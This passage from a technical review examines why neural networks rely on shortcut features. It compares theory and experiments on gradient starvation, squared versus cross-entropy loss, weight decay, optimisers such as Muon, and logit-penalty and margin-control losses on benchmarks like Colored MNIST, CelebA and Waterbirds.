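Squared loss can therefore trade one named feature against another while every singular direction goes its own way. In the earlier linear example, all the examples had the strong feature and one in ten also had the secondary feature. The singular directions are (0.994, 0.109) and (−0.109, 0.994), where the first number in each pair is the part that belongs to the strong feature. The network's response along the first direction approaches its target at a rate of 1.01 and along the second at a rate of 0.089. Adding up their contributions to the secondary feature's coefficient gives

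w₂ = 0.108·(exp(−0.089t) − exp(−1.01t))

The coefficient rose and then returned to zero because the fast direction adds some of the secondary feature and the slow direction later removes it. Without the strong feature, the same rare examples would take the coefficient to 1. The strong feature has therefore completely displaced the secondary one, even though no singular direction has starved another.

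The kernel result shows that squared loss removes one kind of interaction. Whether that helps a named feature depends on how the feature is spread across the singular directions, so I don't think the result justifies a general claim that squared loss protects neglected features.

### The two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea in an ordinary network, using the points in a plane described in the first section. The two classes form interlocking half-moons. The network had 500 hidden units and trained on all the points at once for 10,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the boundaries over ten runs. A gap only 0.1 wide straightened the boundary, which then ran very close to some of the points, although the training loss was almost zero.

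They also tracked the responses to two of the features during training. When the classes became separable, the response to the first feature rose and the response to the second fell. A penalty on large logits reversed both changes. Batch normalisation, longer training and a different coordinate system did not bring back the curved boundary.

The pattern matches the theory, but the demonstration does not directly test the definition, which changes the strength of one feature while holding U and V fixed. Moving the points changes the whole matrix, including the features themselves. The demonstration also has no run with squared loss, which the theory predicts would behave differently.

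### What the 2021 theorem assumes

Four assumptions limit how far the theorem reaches:

- **A fixed kernel.** Φ stays as it was at the start of training, so the network never develops new features. Pezeshki and colleagues note that this is accurate only for very wide networks and that all their experiments used ordinary training, in which the features do change.
- **Two features.** Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to any pair of features in a larger set, but the theorem itself covers only the two-by-two case. With more features, strengthening one could also affect a second by way of a third.
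- **Small, positive overlap.** The effect is proportional to δ when δ is small, so the theorem applies where starvation is slight. In the two-example calculation with δ = 0.05, raising s₁ from 2 to 8 lowers z₂ by only about 2%. The overlap of 0.6 in the demonstration lowers it by nearly half, but it lies well outside the range the proof covers.
- **Weak but nonzero weight decay.** The approximations need μ to be much smaller than the squared strengths, so that every example is already confidently correct at the optimum. But μ can't be zero. Pezeshki and colleagues trained their own Colored MNIST networks without weight decay, so for those runs the theorem has no finite endpoint to describe.

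Puli and colleagues object that the condition on U fails in a simple case where the proposed remedy still works. If U is close to the identity matrix, each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, and any two examples must be nearly orthogonal. Puli's group built a linear task with a strong shortcut and a weaker core feature that determines every label. Two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an average inner product of about 101, so they are far from orthogonal. Yet adding a logit penalty to cross-entropy raised test accuracy from below chance to 100%.

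This objection seems serious to me. The overlap of 101 is only about a quarter of an example's inner product with itself, which is about 400 in that task. But about 900 of the 1,000 training examples share the shortcut in this way once the labels are taken into account, and their combined influence on any one of them is about 200 times its influence on itself. A feature is strong in this task largely because so many examples share it, and a near-identity U rules out that kind of sharing.

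Pezeshki and colleagues also argue separately that the penalty removes the links between examples whatever U is. That argument doesn't explain the penalty's success here, because the links cancel completely only if the model has at least as many parameters as training examples, and this one has 300 coefficients for 1,000 examples. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the penalty's success to the way it favors equal margins.

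Starvation may still occur in the linear task despite this objection. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so features can starve one another even where it fails, as they do in the calculation with an overlap of 0.6. But the theorem can't show that starvation explains the shortcut in the linear task, so that claim needs support from experiments that vary saturation and the final solution separately.

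## Testing whether saturation is the cause

Finding saturation and neglected features in the same network does not show that one caused the other, because a strong feature makes examples confidently correct whether or not it also starves other features. Testing for causation requires controlled comparisons that change only the loss, the data or the optimiser. The linear task that Puli and colleagues used to challenge the gradient starvation theorem is a good place to start, because it is simple enough that one can calculate what effect each change should have.

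### Changing only the loss

Every example in this task has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature equal to the label, and a shortcut equal to +10 or −10. The shortcut's sign matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 features are random noise with a variance of 1. The linear model has fewer coefficients than the 1,000 training examples. It could classify all of these examples correctly using the core feature alone.

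Puli and colleagues trained the model with cross-entropy for 50,000 epochs. Training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹ and training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it conflicted. It had learned the shortcut, then memorised the noise in the roughly 100 training examples where the shortcut conflicted with the label. On the same data, a logit penalty and three other losses that discourage large margins brought test accuracy to about 100%, most of them within 5,000 epochs. The results were similar for a small network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with 98 noise features.

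Their explanation is that cross-entropy leads to the max-margin solution, which can rely on the shortcut because doing so keeps the coefficient vector short. Let B be the size of the shortcut (10 here). A shortcut coefficient of 1/B gives every agreeing example a margin of 1 and every conflicting example a margin of −1, and adds only 1/B² to the vector's squared length. The noise features must then raise the margins of the k conflicting examples by 2 each. In d dimensions, each example's noise has a squared length of about d and is nearly orthogonal to the noise in other examples, so raising these margins adds about 4k/d to the squared length of the coefficient vector.

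A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a coefficient of 1, so its weight vector has a squared length of 1. Puli and colleagues prove that if d is large enough relative to k, and B is large enough relative to √(d/k), the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Memorised noise does not help on new examples, so this classifier is right at most half the time when the shortcut conflicts with the label.

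They also prove that if a linear classifier gives all the training examples the same positive margin b, and there are more examples than features, then with probability 1 its core coefficient is b and all its other coefficients are zero. This is because each example adds one equation for the coefficients. With more equations than unknowns and random noise in each, at most one solution can satisfy them all, and a classifier that uses only the core feature already does.

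The same argument applies to squared loss. The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when every example has a margin of exactly 1, so the only exact fit uses the core feature alone. Unlike the minimum-norm results described earlier, this result doesn't depend on the starting point or the optimiser, provided that training converges.

This control rules out explanations based only on the data or the strength of the shortcut, because both were the same in the failed and successful runs. It doesn't show that saturation is the cause, because a finite-target loss also changes the solution that training approaches.

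The max-margin explanation also has a difficulty at the size of the actual experiment. With the constants in the published proof, 100 conflicting examples would require more than four billion dimensions, but the experiment had 300. At k = 100 and d = 300, the solution constructed in the proof has a squared length of about 0.01 + 1.33 = 1.34, which is more than using the core feature requires.

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a standard tool for random data of this kind, gives a sharper estimate. It suggests that any classifier that fits these 1,000 examples and relies on the shortcut at least as much as on the core feature has a squared length of about 1.6 or more. The max-margin solution should therefore rely mainly on the core feature and do well on the test set. If the estimate is right, the earlier theorem describes a real danger in very high dimensions, but the failed run needs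 another explanation, such as incomplete convergence or the optimiser.

### Removing the noise

The model can also fit the conflicting examples by memorising noise. Removing the noise tests whether a strong shortcut and a saturating loss are enough to keep secondary features suppressed.

Suppose that only the shortcut and the core feature remain. Let b be the core coefficient and a the shortcut's contribution to the margin, which is 10 times its coefficient. Agreeing examples have a margin of b + a and conflicting ones a margin of b − a, so the core feature decides the conflicting examples as soon as b exceeds a. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps on the average loss, the coefficients follow

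da/dt = 100·[0.9·g(b + a) − 0.1·g(b − a)]

db/dt = 0.9·g(b + a) + 0.1·g(b − a)

The factor of 100 makes the shortcut far quicker to learn. Its coefficient, a, rises almost at once to the level where the two groups' gradients on it cancel, and the core coefficient, b, then grows slowly. Under the exponential loss, a levels off at (log 9)/2, or about 1.10, and b is then close to log(1 + 0.6t). The core coefficient therefore overtakes the shortcut coefficient when 1 + 0.6t = 3, at t ≈ 3.3.

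The table gives the corresponding times for four losses, and the time the core coefficient would take to reach the same value without the shortcut.

| Loss | Core feature wins on conflicting examples at | Core coefficient at that time | Time to reach it without the shortcut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 2.8 times |
| Hinge | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 times |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 1.7 times |
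| Logistic | 10.1 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 2.2 times |

The core feature comes to dominate under every loss, but this takes about six times as long with logistic loss as with squared loss. Part of that gap is due to scale. Doubling the logistic loss, so that both losses start with a gradient weight of 1, cuts its time to about 5.1.

The rarity of conflicting examples matters much more than the choice of loss. If the shortcut agrees with 99% of labels instead of 90%, the times rise to about 17 for squared loss, 45 for exponential loss and 165 for logistic loss. If it agrees with every label, no conflicting examples correct the model, and the two features contribute to the logit in a ratio of 100 to 1 under any loss, as in the earlier calculation with identical examples.

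A strong shortcut and a saturating loss are not enough to make a model neglect the core feature permanently. If some training examples conflict with the shortcut and the model can fit them only by using the core feature, the neglect eventually ends, and the loss affects only how long that takes. If training stops early, the model could still be relying on the shortcut.

The last column shows the results of the counterfactual test proposed at the start of the report. The shortcut slows learning of the core feature under all four losses, and the slowdown is larger under squared and hinge loss than under the two losses with exponential tails. This is evidence against the view that a feature's learning speed depends only on its own strength. It is also evidence against attributing the slowdown to the exponential tail, since any loss whose gradient shrinks on well-fitted examples can produce it.

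Reducing the number of noise features has a similar effect to removing them. Puli and colleagues describe a run with 200 dimensions and 1,000 examples in which a model trained with cross-entropy still gave the shortcut some weight but reached 100% test accuracy. By the same high-dimensional estimate, the shortcut and the noise can together fit 1,000 training examples only if there are more than about 256 noise features. The model therefore has to use the core feature when there are 198 noise features, but not when there are 298. Since both runs used cross-entropy, the number of noise features would account for the difference in their results.

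### Making the core feature noisy

So far the core feature has matched the label perfectly. Real core features rarely do, because a bird may be half hidden or a photograph badly lit. Suppose now that the core feature is the label plus random noise with variance v, the shortcut still agrees with 90% of labels, and there are no other features.

With unlimited training data, the best linear model under squared loss solves two equations:

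100·w₁ + 8·w₂ = 8

8·w₁ + (1 + v)·w₂ = 1

Here w₁ is the shortcut coefficient and w₂ the core coefficient. The 8 is the average product of the shortcut and the label, 10 × (0.9 − 0.1). The solution is w₁ = 8v/(36 + 100v) and w₂ = 36/(36 + 100v), so the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core coefficient is

10·w₁ / w₂ = 80v/36 ≈ 2.22v

With a perfect core feature, v is 0 and squared loss gives the shortcut no weight. As v grows, the model relies more on the shortcut, and above a variance of 0.45 the shortcut outweighs a typical core feature. The shortcut's size cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether its values are ±1 or ±1,000. The model relies on the shortcut because it carries information about the label that the noisy core feature lacks, not because optimisation failed.

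Cross-entropy also has an exact solution. The true log-odds of the label are 2/v times the core feature plus or minus log 9, depending on the sign of the shortcut. A linear model can represent this, so minimizing cross-entropy recovers it given enough data. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight is then (log 9)·v/2, or about 1.10v, which is half the ratio under squared loss.

| Noise variance v | Classifier | Accuracy, shortcut agrees | Accuracy, shortcut conflicts | Training-distribution accuracy |
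|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Core feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | Cross-entropy | 99.5% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | Squared loss | 99.9% | 81.3% | 98.0% |
| 1 | Core feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | Squared loss | 99.9% | 11.1% | 91.1% |

Squared loss does worse than cross-entropy on conflicting examples at both noise levels, whereas it does better in the linear task with a perfect core feature. Squared loss penalizes outputs that are far from the target in either direction. The noisy core feature makes the outputs vary, while the shortcut always adds or subtracts the same amount, so squared loss puts more weight on the shortcut than the odds justify.

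This control rules out the general claim that replacing cross-entropy with squared loss removes shortcuts. Whether the replacement helps depends on how well the core feature predicts the label in the data.

### Squared loss in clustered data

The theory of Lim and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for clustered data. They model the training set as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, with large clusters for examples that have the shortcut and small ones for examples that conflict with it. For a linear network trained with squared loss, and clusters whose centres are orthogonal, the size of the coefficient along the direction of cluster k is

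πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its centre and s is the average variance within clusters. The formula describes the best linear function for the data, so it doesn't depend on the kernel regime.

Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%, both with centres of length 1.

| Variance within clusters | Coefficient, large cluster | Coefficient, small cluster | Ratio |
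|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 5.2 |

Tight clusters get nearly equal coefficients whatever their size, and the large cluster dominates only when the clusters are spread out. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters in a plane. Changing the cluster sizes tilted the decision boundary when the variance was large, but had no visible effect when the variance was very small.

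The large cluster's direction is also the quicker one to learn. The speed along each direction is proportional to s + πₖ‖μₖ‖², so with a variance of 0.1 the network learns the large cluster's direction five times as fast as the small one's. Speed and final influence need not go together, however. Lim and colleagues point out that moving a cluster's centre further out raises the speed but can lower the coefficient. (The cluster's contribution to the output at its own centre is the coefficient times ‖μₖ‖, and that still rises.)

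The argument that max-margin solutions are not the only cause of shortcut learning also draws on logit penalties. A very strong penalty shrinks all the outputs towards zero, where every example has a gradient weight of about 0.5. With the weights nearly equal, the direction of the classifier approaches the one squared loss would give. If squared loss relies on the shortcut, so does cross-entropy with a strong enough penalty. In the noisy-core example, strengthening the penalty would raise the ratio from 1.10v to 2.22v, roughly doubling the reliance on the shortcut.

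A model trained with squared loss doesn't use the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' theorem but does in Lim and colleagues' formula, because the two make different assumptions about the core feature. Puli and colleagues put all the noise in separate features and leave the core feature perfect. Lim and colleagues' clusters spread in every direction, including the one that distinguishes the classes, so no single direction gives every example the same margin. Both results can hold, and which is the better guide for a given dataset depends on whether its core feature is closer to perfect or to noisy.

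Their evidence from real photographs is weaker than the theory. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, squared loss and a logit penalty, and compared its predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels". On Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The results were nearly the same under all three losses, which fits the claim that the loss is not the main cause. But the gaps between the two kinds of label are about a percentage point or less, and one would expect a small gap in that direction because the shortcut labels are based on the network's own predictions.

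### Noisy labels and weight decay

Noise in the labels has a different effect from noise in the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression with squared loss when the labels depend only on the core feature and random error. To measure reliance on the shortcut, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated input, then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the shortcut.

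Without weight decay, and with enough examples for a unique solution, they prove that this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Label errors make the coefficients less precise but don't bias them towards the shortcut, even though the shortcut and the core feature are strongly correlated.

Weight decay changes this. The linear task with two features and a perfect core feature shows how. Adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the average squared error gives

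shortcut's contribution / core coefficient = 80λ/(36 + λ)

The ratio is zero when λ is zero, passes 1 when λ is about 0.46 and reaches 2.2 when λ is 1. The penalty favours the shortcut because the shortcut's large values need only a small coefficient. Adding random noise of variance λ to every input feature would change the solution in exactly the same way, which is why the variance s appears where a penalty would in Lim and colleagues' formula.

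Bombari and Mondelli show that reliance on a shortcut can be hard to avoid by ordinary tuning. Under certain conditions on the data, including enough examples, the penalty that minimises the test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising. Because the shortcut helps on test data from the same source, someone who tunes weight decay on such data will tend to choose a setting that uses it. They also whitened the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures from CIFAR-10 to different degrees. Whitening spreads the variation more evenly over many directions, which makes the background harder to learn. Reliance on the background fell as the whitening increased, with squared loss used throughout.

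Puli and colleagues found a related effect with cross-entropy. In an 800-dimensional version of the linear task, a weight decay of only 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, while stronger weight decay did worse than none. They suggest that limiting the length of the coefficient vector pushes the model towards the feature that needs a smaller coefficient.

A model with more parameters than examples can behave as if it had weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random features models, which pass the input through a large, fixed random layer and train only the layer after it. Such a model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, whose size depends on the activation function. With squared loss, 400-dimensional features and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relies on the shortcut even without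 explicit weight decay. A more nearly linear activation gives a penalty of about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappears.

Squared loss has a limit in the linear task because uniform margins guarantee reliance on the core feature only while there are more examples than features. With D noise features and n examples, where D is larger than n, the smallest-norm exact fit behaves roughly like the two-feature model with λ = (D − n)/n. For 1,000 examples, the shortcut overtakes the core feature at about 1,460 noise features. With 10,000 noise features, the shortcut contributes about 16 times as much as the core feature, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the loss has a finite target.

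These calculations show that an exponential tail is not necessary for shortcut reliance. Squared loss has no such tail, but noise in the core feature, weight decay or surplus parameters can each make a model trained with it rely on the shortcut.

### Changing only the optimiser

If the shape of the loss decided which feature a network uses, two optimisers minimising the same loss on the same data should end up relying on the same feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with stochastic gradient descent and Muon, an optimiser popular for language models. For each weight matrix, Muon splits the update into its singular directions and gives them all roughly the same strength, so the weights move about as fast along weak directions as along strong ones.

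The paper compares gradient descent with an idealised form of Muon on a two-layer linear network with squared loss. The time needed to learn a component of strength s is proportional to 1/s under gradient descent and to √s under the idealised Muon. Gradient descent therefore learns a component with a strength of 100 in a hundredth of the time it needs for one with a strength of 1. Muon takes 10 times as long to learn the stronger component, because both grow at the same speed and the stronger one has further to grow.

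The main experiment used convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss. Each training image also contained one lit pixel whose position indicated the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to classify the image. The researchers then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the shape. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent predicted the shape's digit more often than the pixel's, and the network trained with Muon did the opposite.

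Making the pixel brighter reversed the optimisers' ranking on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because the digit's shape was the stronger feature and gradient descent learned it first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature. The ranking uses each network's peak accuracy on these digits during training, not its final accuracy.

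The gradient weight at any given margin was the same for both optimisers, so the loss alone cannot explain which feature dominated. Saturation may still have contributed, because the optimisers lead to different margins at different times and the experiment didn't hold the margins fixed.

A second experiment in the same paper also removes the exponential tail, by using squared loss, which has a finite target. A linear network had to translate four symbols from seven input formats into seven output formats, and saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. Gradient descent and the idealised Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly. The network trained with gradient descent also handled the combinations it had never seen, while the one trained with Muon had memorised the training combinations separately. In this experiment, the optimiser determined whether the network found the common structure.

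Muon would not equalise anything in the linear shortcut task, because a model with a single output has only one row of coefficients, and one row has only one singular direction. The idealised Muon would change the length of each step but not its direction, so with small steps it would follow the same path as gradient descent.

Adam behaves differently, which may explain the remaining puzzle from the 300-dimensional run. As noted earlier, Adam in linear models favours the classifier whose largest coefficient is smallest. Spreading small coefficients over hundreds of noise features does not raise that maximum. Applying the high-dimensional estimate to this classifier gives an accuracy of about 84% on test examples where the shortcut agrees and 21% where it conflicts, whereas the ordinary max-margin solution should classify nearly all examples in both groups correctly. Puli and colleagues observed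 about 90% and 30%. They report using AdamW, a version of Adam, for their run with weight decay. If they used a similar optimiser for the run without weight decay, the failure owed as much to the optimiser as to cross-entropy. Repeating that run with plain gradient descent would be an easy way to test this.

On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy with cross-entropy varied by more than 20 points between combinations of learning rate and weight decay, even with the same optimiser. The best network reached 72.8% with a large learning rate and strong weight decay. Its training loss was about 0.4 both on pictures that matched the shortcut and on those that didn't. If every example had that loss, each would have a gradient weight of about 0.33, so this network was far from saturated. A run with a smaller learning rate fitted the pictures that matched the shortcut more closely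 than the others, and its worst-group accuracy was about 20 points lower.

This is some of the better evidence that saturation plays a role, because the loss function stayed the same while the margins changed. But it is still only a correlation, since the researchers chose both the settings and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, and a large learning rate changes more than the margins. Strong weight decay is also not a dependable remedy, since it sharply lowered worst-group accuracy in Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment.

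### Giving mistakes less weight

The remaining control tries to make neglect worse on purpose. Generalised cross-entropy is a loss that gives less weight to examples the network gets wrong. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, the loss and its gradient weight are

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

g = p^q · (1 − p)

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used it with q = 0.7 in *Learning from Failure* to train a deliberately biased network. Alongside it, they trained a second network that gave more weight to the examples the biased one found difficult.

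| Margin | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.0067 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.030 | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.0067 |

Cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy give confidently correct examples almost the same gradient weight, so they saturate at the same rate. They differ on misclassified examples. An example at a margin of −2 has 7.4 times the gradient weight of one at +2 under cross-entropy, but only 1.8 times under generalised cross-entropy. At −5, generalised cross-entropy gives an example almost no weight.

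In the noise-free linear task, this is enough to prolong the neglect of the core feature considerably. The conflicting examples start out misclassified and are the only ones whose gradients oppose the shortcut. With their influence reduced, the shortcut's contribution to the margin climbs to about 6, compared with about 2 under cross-entropy. The core feature then takes more than 100 units of time to outweigh the shortcut on conflicting examples, compared with 10.1 under cross-entropy. The smaller gradient weight at the start accounts for only a factor of about 1.6 in this slowdown. The core feature still outweighs the shortcut eventually, because the conflicting examples never lose their influence completely.

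A loss can increase a network's reliance on a shortcut without saturating any faster on easy examples. When the secondary feature is needed mainly for examples that the strong feature misclassifies, the gradient weight at negative margins matters at least as much as the tail. Two losses with the same tail can therefore behave very differently, so an experiment that compares losses should also record the gradient weights of misclassified examples.

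## Penalising large logits and capping margins

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so it never stops pushing logits up. Adding a cost for large logits gives each example a finite margin at which its loss is lowest. *Gradient Starvation* calls this method spectral decoupling and uses the loss

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·f²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With labels of +1 and −1, f² equals m², so the loss still depends only on the margin. Its slope is zero at the margin m* where

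1/(1 + exp(m*)) = λm*

The left side is how strongly cross-entropy pushes the margin up, and the right side is how strongly the penalty pulls it down. They balance at a margin of 1.63 (84% confidence) for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 (97% confidence) for λ = 0.01. Cutting λ tenfold only roughly doubles the margin because the push from cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows.

Pezeshki and colleagues give an intuitive reason why the penalty should help a network learn a secondary feature. Midway through training, a network can lower an example's loss by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of other examples that the network already classifies confidently, which the penalty discourages. This argument applies only when examples differ in the features they contain, as the earlier control calculation with identical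 examples shows.

### Decoupling and uniform margins

Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the penalty's success to decoupling, while Puli and colleagues attribute it to uniform margins. In the kernel regime, both explanations describe the same solution if the network can fit every example exactly.

Every example's loss is lowest at m*. If some setting of the parameters gives all the examples that margin, no other setting can have a lower total loss. In Pezeshki and colleagues' dual problem, the penalty changes the equation for each example to

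dα/dt = η·[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

where α is now only the cross-entropy part of the gradient weight, 1/(1 + exp(m)). The matrices U and S, which linked the examples, have dropped out. When α stops changing, the margin equals α/λ, which is the equation for m* again. All the examples solve the same equation independently, so they all end up with the same margin.

Squared loss with targets of +m* and −m* has the same exact fits as the penalised loss. Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest-norm exact fit under either loss, so the two final classifiers are identical. Changing λ rescales the logits without changing any predicted class. In the earlier two-example calculation, the final responses with λ = 0.1 are 2.29 and 0.33, however strong the first feature is. The second response is 14% of the first, as it was under squared loss.

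Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that the two losses also agree when the penalty is very strong, even if the model can't fit the data exactly. Near a margin of zero, cross-entropy is close to the parabola log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. Adding the penalty gives another parabola, lowest at m = 1/(2λ + 0.5), which is equivalent to squared loss with that target. For λ = 1, the approximation gives a target of 0.400 and the exact equation gives 0.401. In Lim and colleagues' demonstration with four clusters in a plane, a small nonlinear network with λ = 1 had essentially the same decision boundary as one trained with squared loss. Adding the penalty to squared loss did not move the boundary, because the penalty only shrinks the targets.

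The equivalence applies to the end of training. During ordinary gradient descent, a step on one example still changes the margins of others, and the network still learns strong features first. Close to the target, a feature's response approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the curvature of the loss, which is 1 for squared loss, 0.24 for λ = 0.1 and 0.042 for λ = 0.01. At the same learning rate, a weak feature takes about 4 times as long to settle with λ = 0.1 as with squared loss, and about 24 times as long with λ = 0.01. With a weak penalty, training may stop long before the network reaches the solution the theory predicts.

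### Other margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues use the term "margin control" for the logit penalty and three losses of their own. Each loss falls until the margin reaches a target, then rises. The targets and gradient weights in the table are worked examples.

| Loss | Formula | Target margin | Gradient weight at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm² | 1.18 for λ = 0.1 | −2.0 |
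| Log penalty | log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ·log(1 + m²) | 2.65 for λ = 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Damped loss | log(1 + exp(−d)), where d = m·(1 − σ(m/T)) | 1.28 for T = 1 | −0.0002 |
| Stitched loss | log(1 + exp(−m)) up to m = u, then log(1 + exp(m − 2u)) | 1 for u = 1 | −1.0 |

Puli and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their λ of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 in Pezeshki and colleagues' formula.

The damped loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The product, d, reaches its maximum of 0.278T when the margin is 1.278T. The paper gives 0.278T as the loss's target, but this is the value of d rather than the margin.

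These losses differ in how they correct examples that overshoot the target. The logit penalty's corrective gradient grows with the overshoot. The damped loss has almost no gradient at a margin of 10, so it would barely correct an example that got that far. The stitched loss mirrors cross-entropy around u, so its gradient weight jumps from positive to negative at u instead of passing smoothly through zero.

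Puli and colleagues warn that capping every margin on imbalanced data could lead a network to fit the larger class first and overfit the smaller one. The larger class makes up more than 75% of the examples in all three of their benchmarks, so they give each class its own temperature or target logit.

### Colored MNIST

The logit penalty raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23.7% to 68.4%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 67.1% and a related method, REx, reached 68.7%, but both require a record of which training set each image came from, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues trained the penalised network on the two sets merged. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

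Tuning on the test environment matters a lot because the penalised loss doesn't favour shape. When colour and shape conflict in the merged training data, the label matches the colour about 65% of the time. For each combination of colour and shape, the average penalised loss is lowest at a logit whose sign matches the more common label, whatever the value of λ. A network that fully minimised this loss without memorising individual images would therefore classify by colour and score about 10% on the test set.

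The 68.4% therefore probably depends on the path training took and where it stopped. Pezeshki and colleagues turned on the penalty after 450 of 2,000 steps, a setting they chose by searching on the test environment. They point out that ordinary overfitting began at about the same step, so it might be possible to choose when to turn on the penalty without test data, but they did not test this.

The listed penalty coefficient is 0.00002. With this value, the formula above gives a target margin of about 8.7, which does not fit the modest confidence the network showed on blank coloured images. The experiment presumably scaled the penalty differently, so copying the coefficient into other code is unlikely to reproduce the result.

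Pezeshki and colleagues also tested whether the penalty protects image classifiers from small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on unaltered images changed little. They chose λ partly based on accuracy under attack. The attack also follows the network's gradients, which a changed loss can make less useful to the attacker without making the network more robust.

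### CelebA and a better baseline

On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues report a rise in worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO reached 87.8% on the worst group. The penalised network used a variant of the loss that pulls the logit towards a value γ instead of towards zero:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·(f − γ)²

The best settings differed greatly between the two hair colours, with λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair. If the network has a single logit that is positive for blond, the logits settle at −1.6 for dark-haired examples and +4.0 for blond ones. (If γ instead measures distance towards the correct class, dark-haired examples settle at a margin of 1.9.) The midpoint between −1.6 and +4.0 is +1.2, but the network predicts "blond" for any logit above zero.

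These settings fit the earlier suspicion that some of the gain comes from predicting "blond" more often. A simple control would be to train a model with plain cross-entropy and tune its decision threshold on the same validation data. Pezeshki and colleagues also report using the Adam optimiser for the penalised runs but don't say whether they used it for the baseline.

Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-tuned baseline. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. For every method, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay as well as the method's own settings.

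They also included two methods that first train an ordinary network to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut. Just Train Twice then gives more weight to the examples this network got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast trains a second network to represent examples of the same class alike even when their guessed shortcut values differ. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. "With" means they chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and "without" means they used only class labels and chose settings by validation accuracy averaged over the classes.

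| Method | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Logit penalty | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
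| Stitched loss | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

The logit penalty's advantage on CelebA shrinks from 43 points in *Gradient Starvation* to 8.6 with group labels and 12.8 without them. Group labels alone raise the cross-entropy baseline by 15.3 points, more than the penalty does with or without them. The 8.6-point gain is uncertain because the baseline's standard deviation over two runs is 9.4 points, which means their accuracies differed by at least 13 points. The gains of 7 to 10 points on Waterbirds and CivilComments are large compared with the variation between runs.

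Puli and colleagues tried only eight settings for cross-entropy, combining four weight decays with two learning rates. If they crossed these with every target they list for the logit penalty, they tried 96 settings for that penalty on the photographs. They tried only 24 for the damped loss, which still beat cross-entropy on every dataset, so the larger search probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

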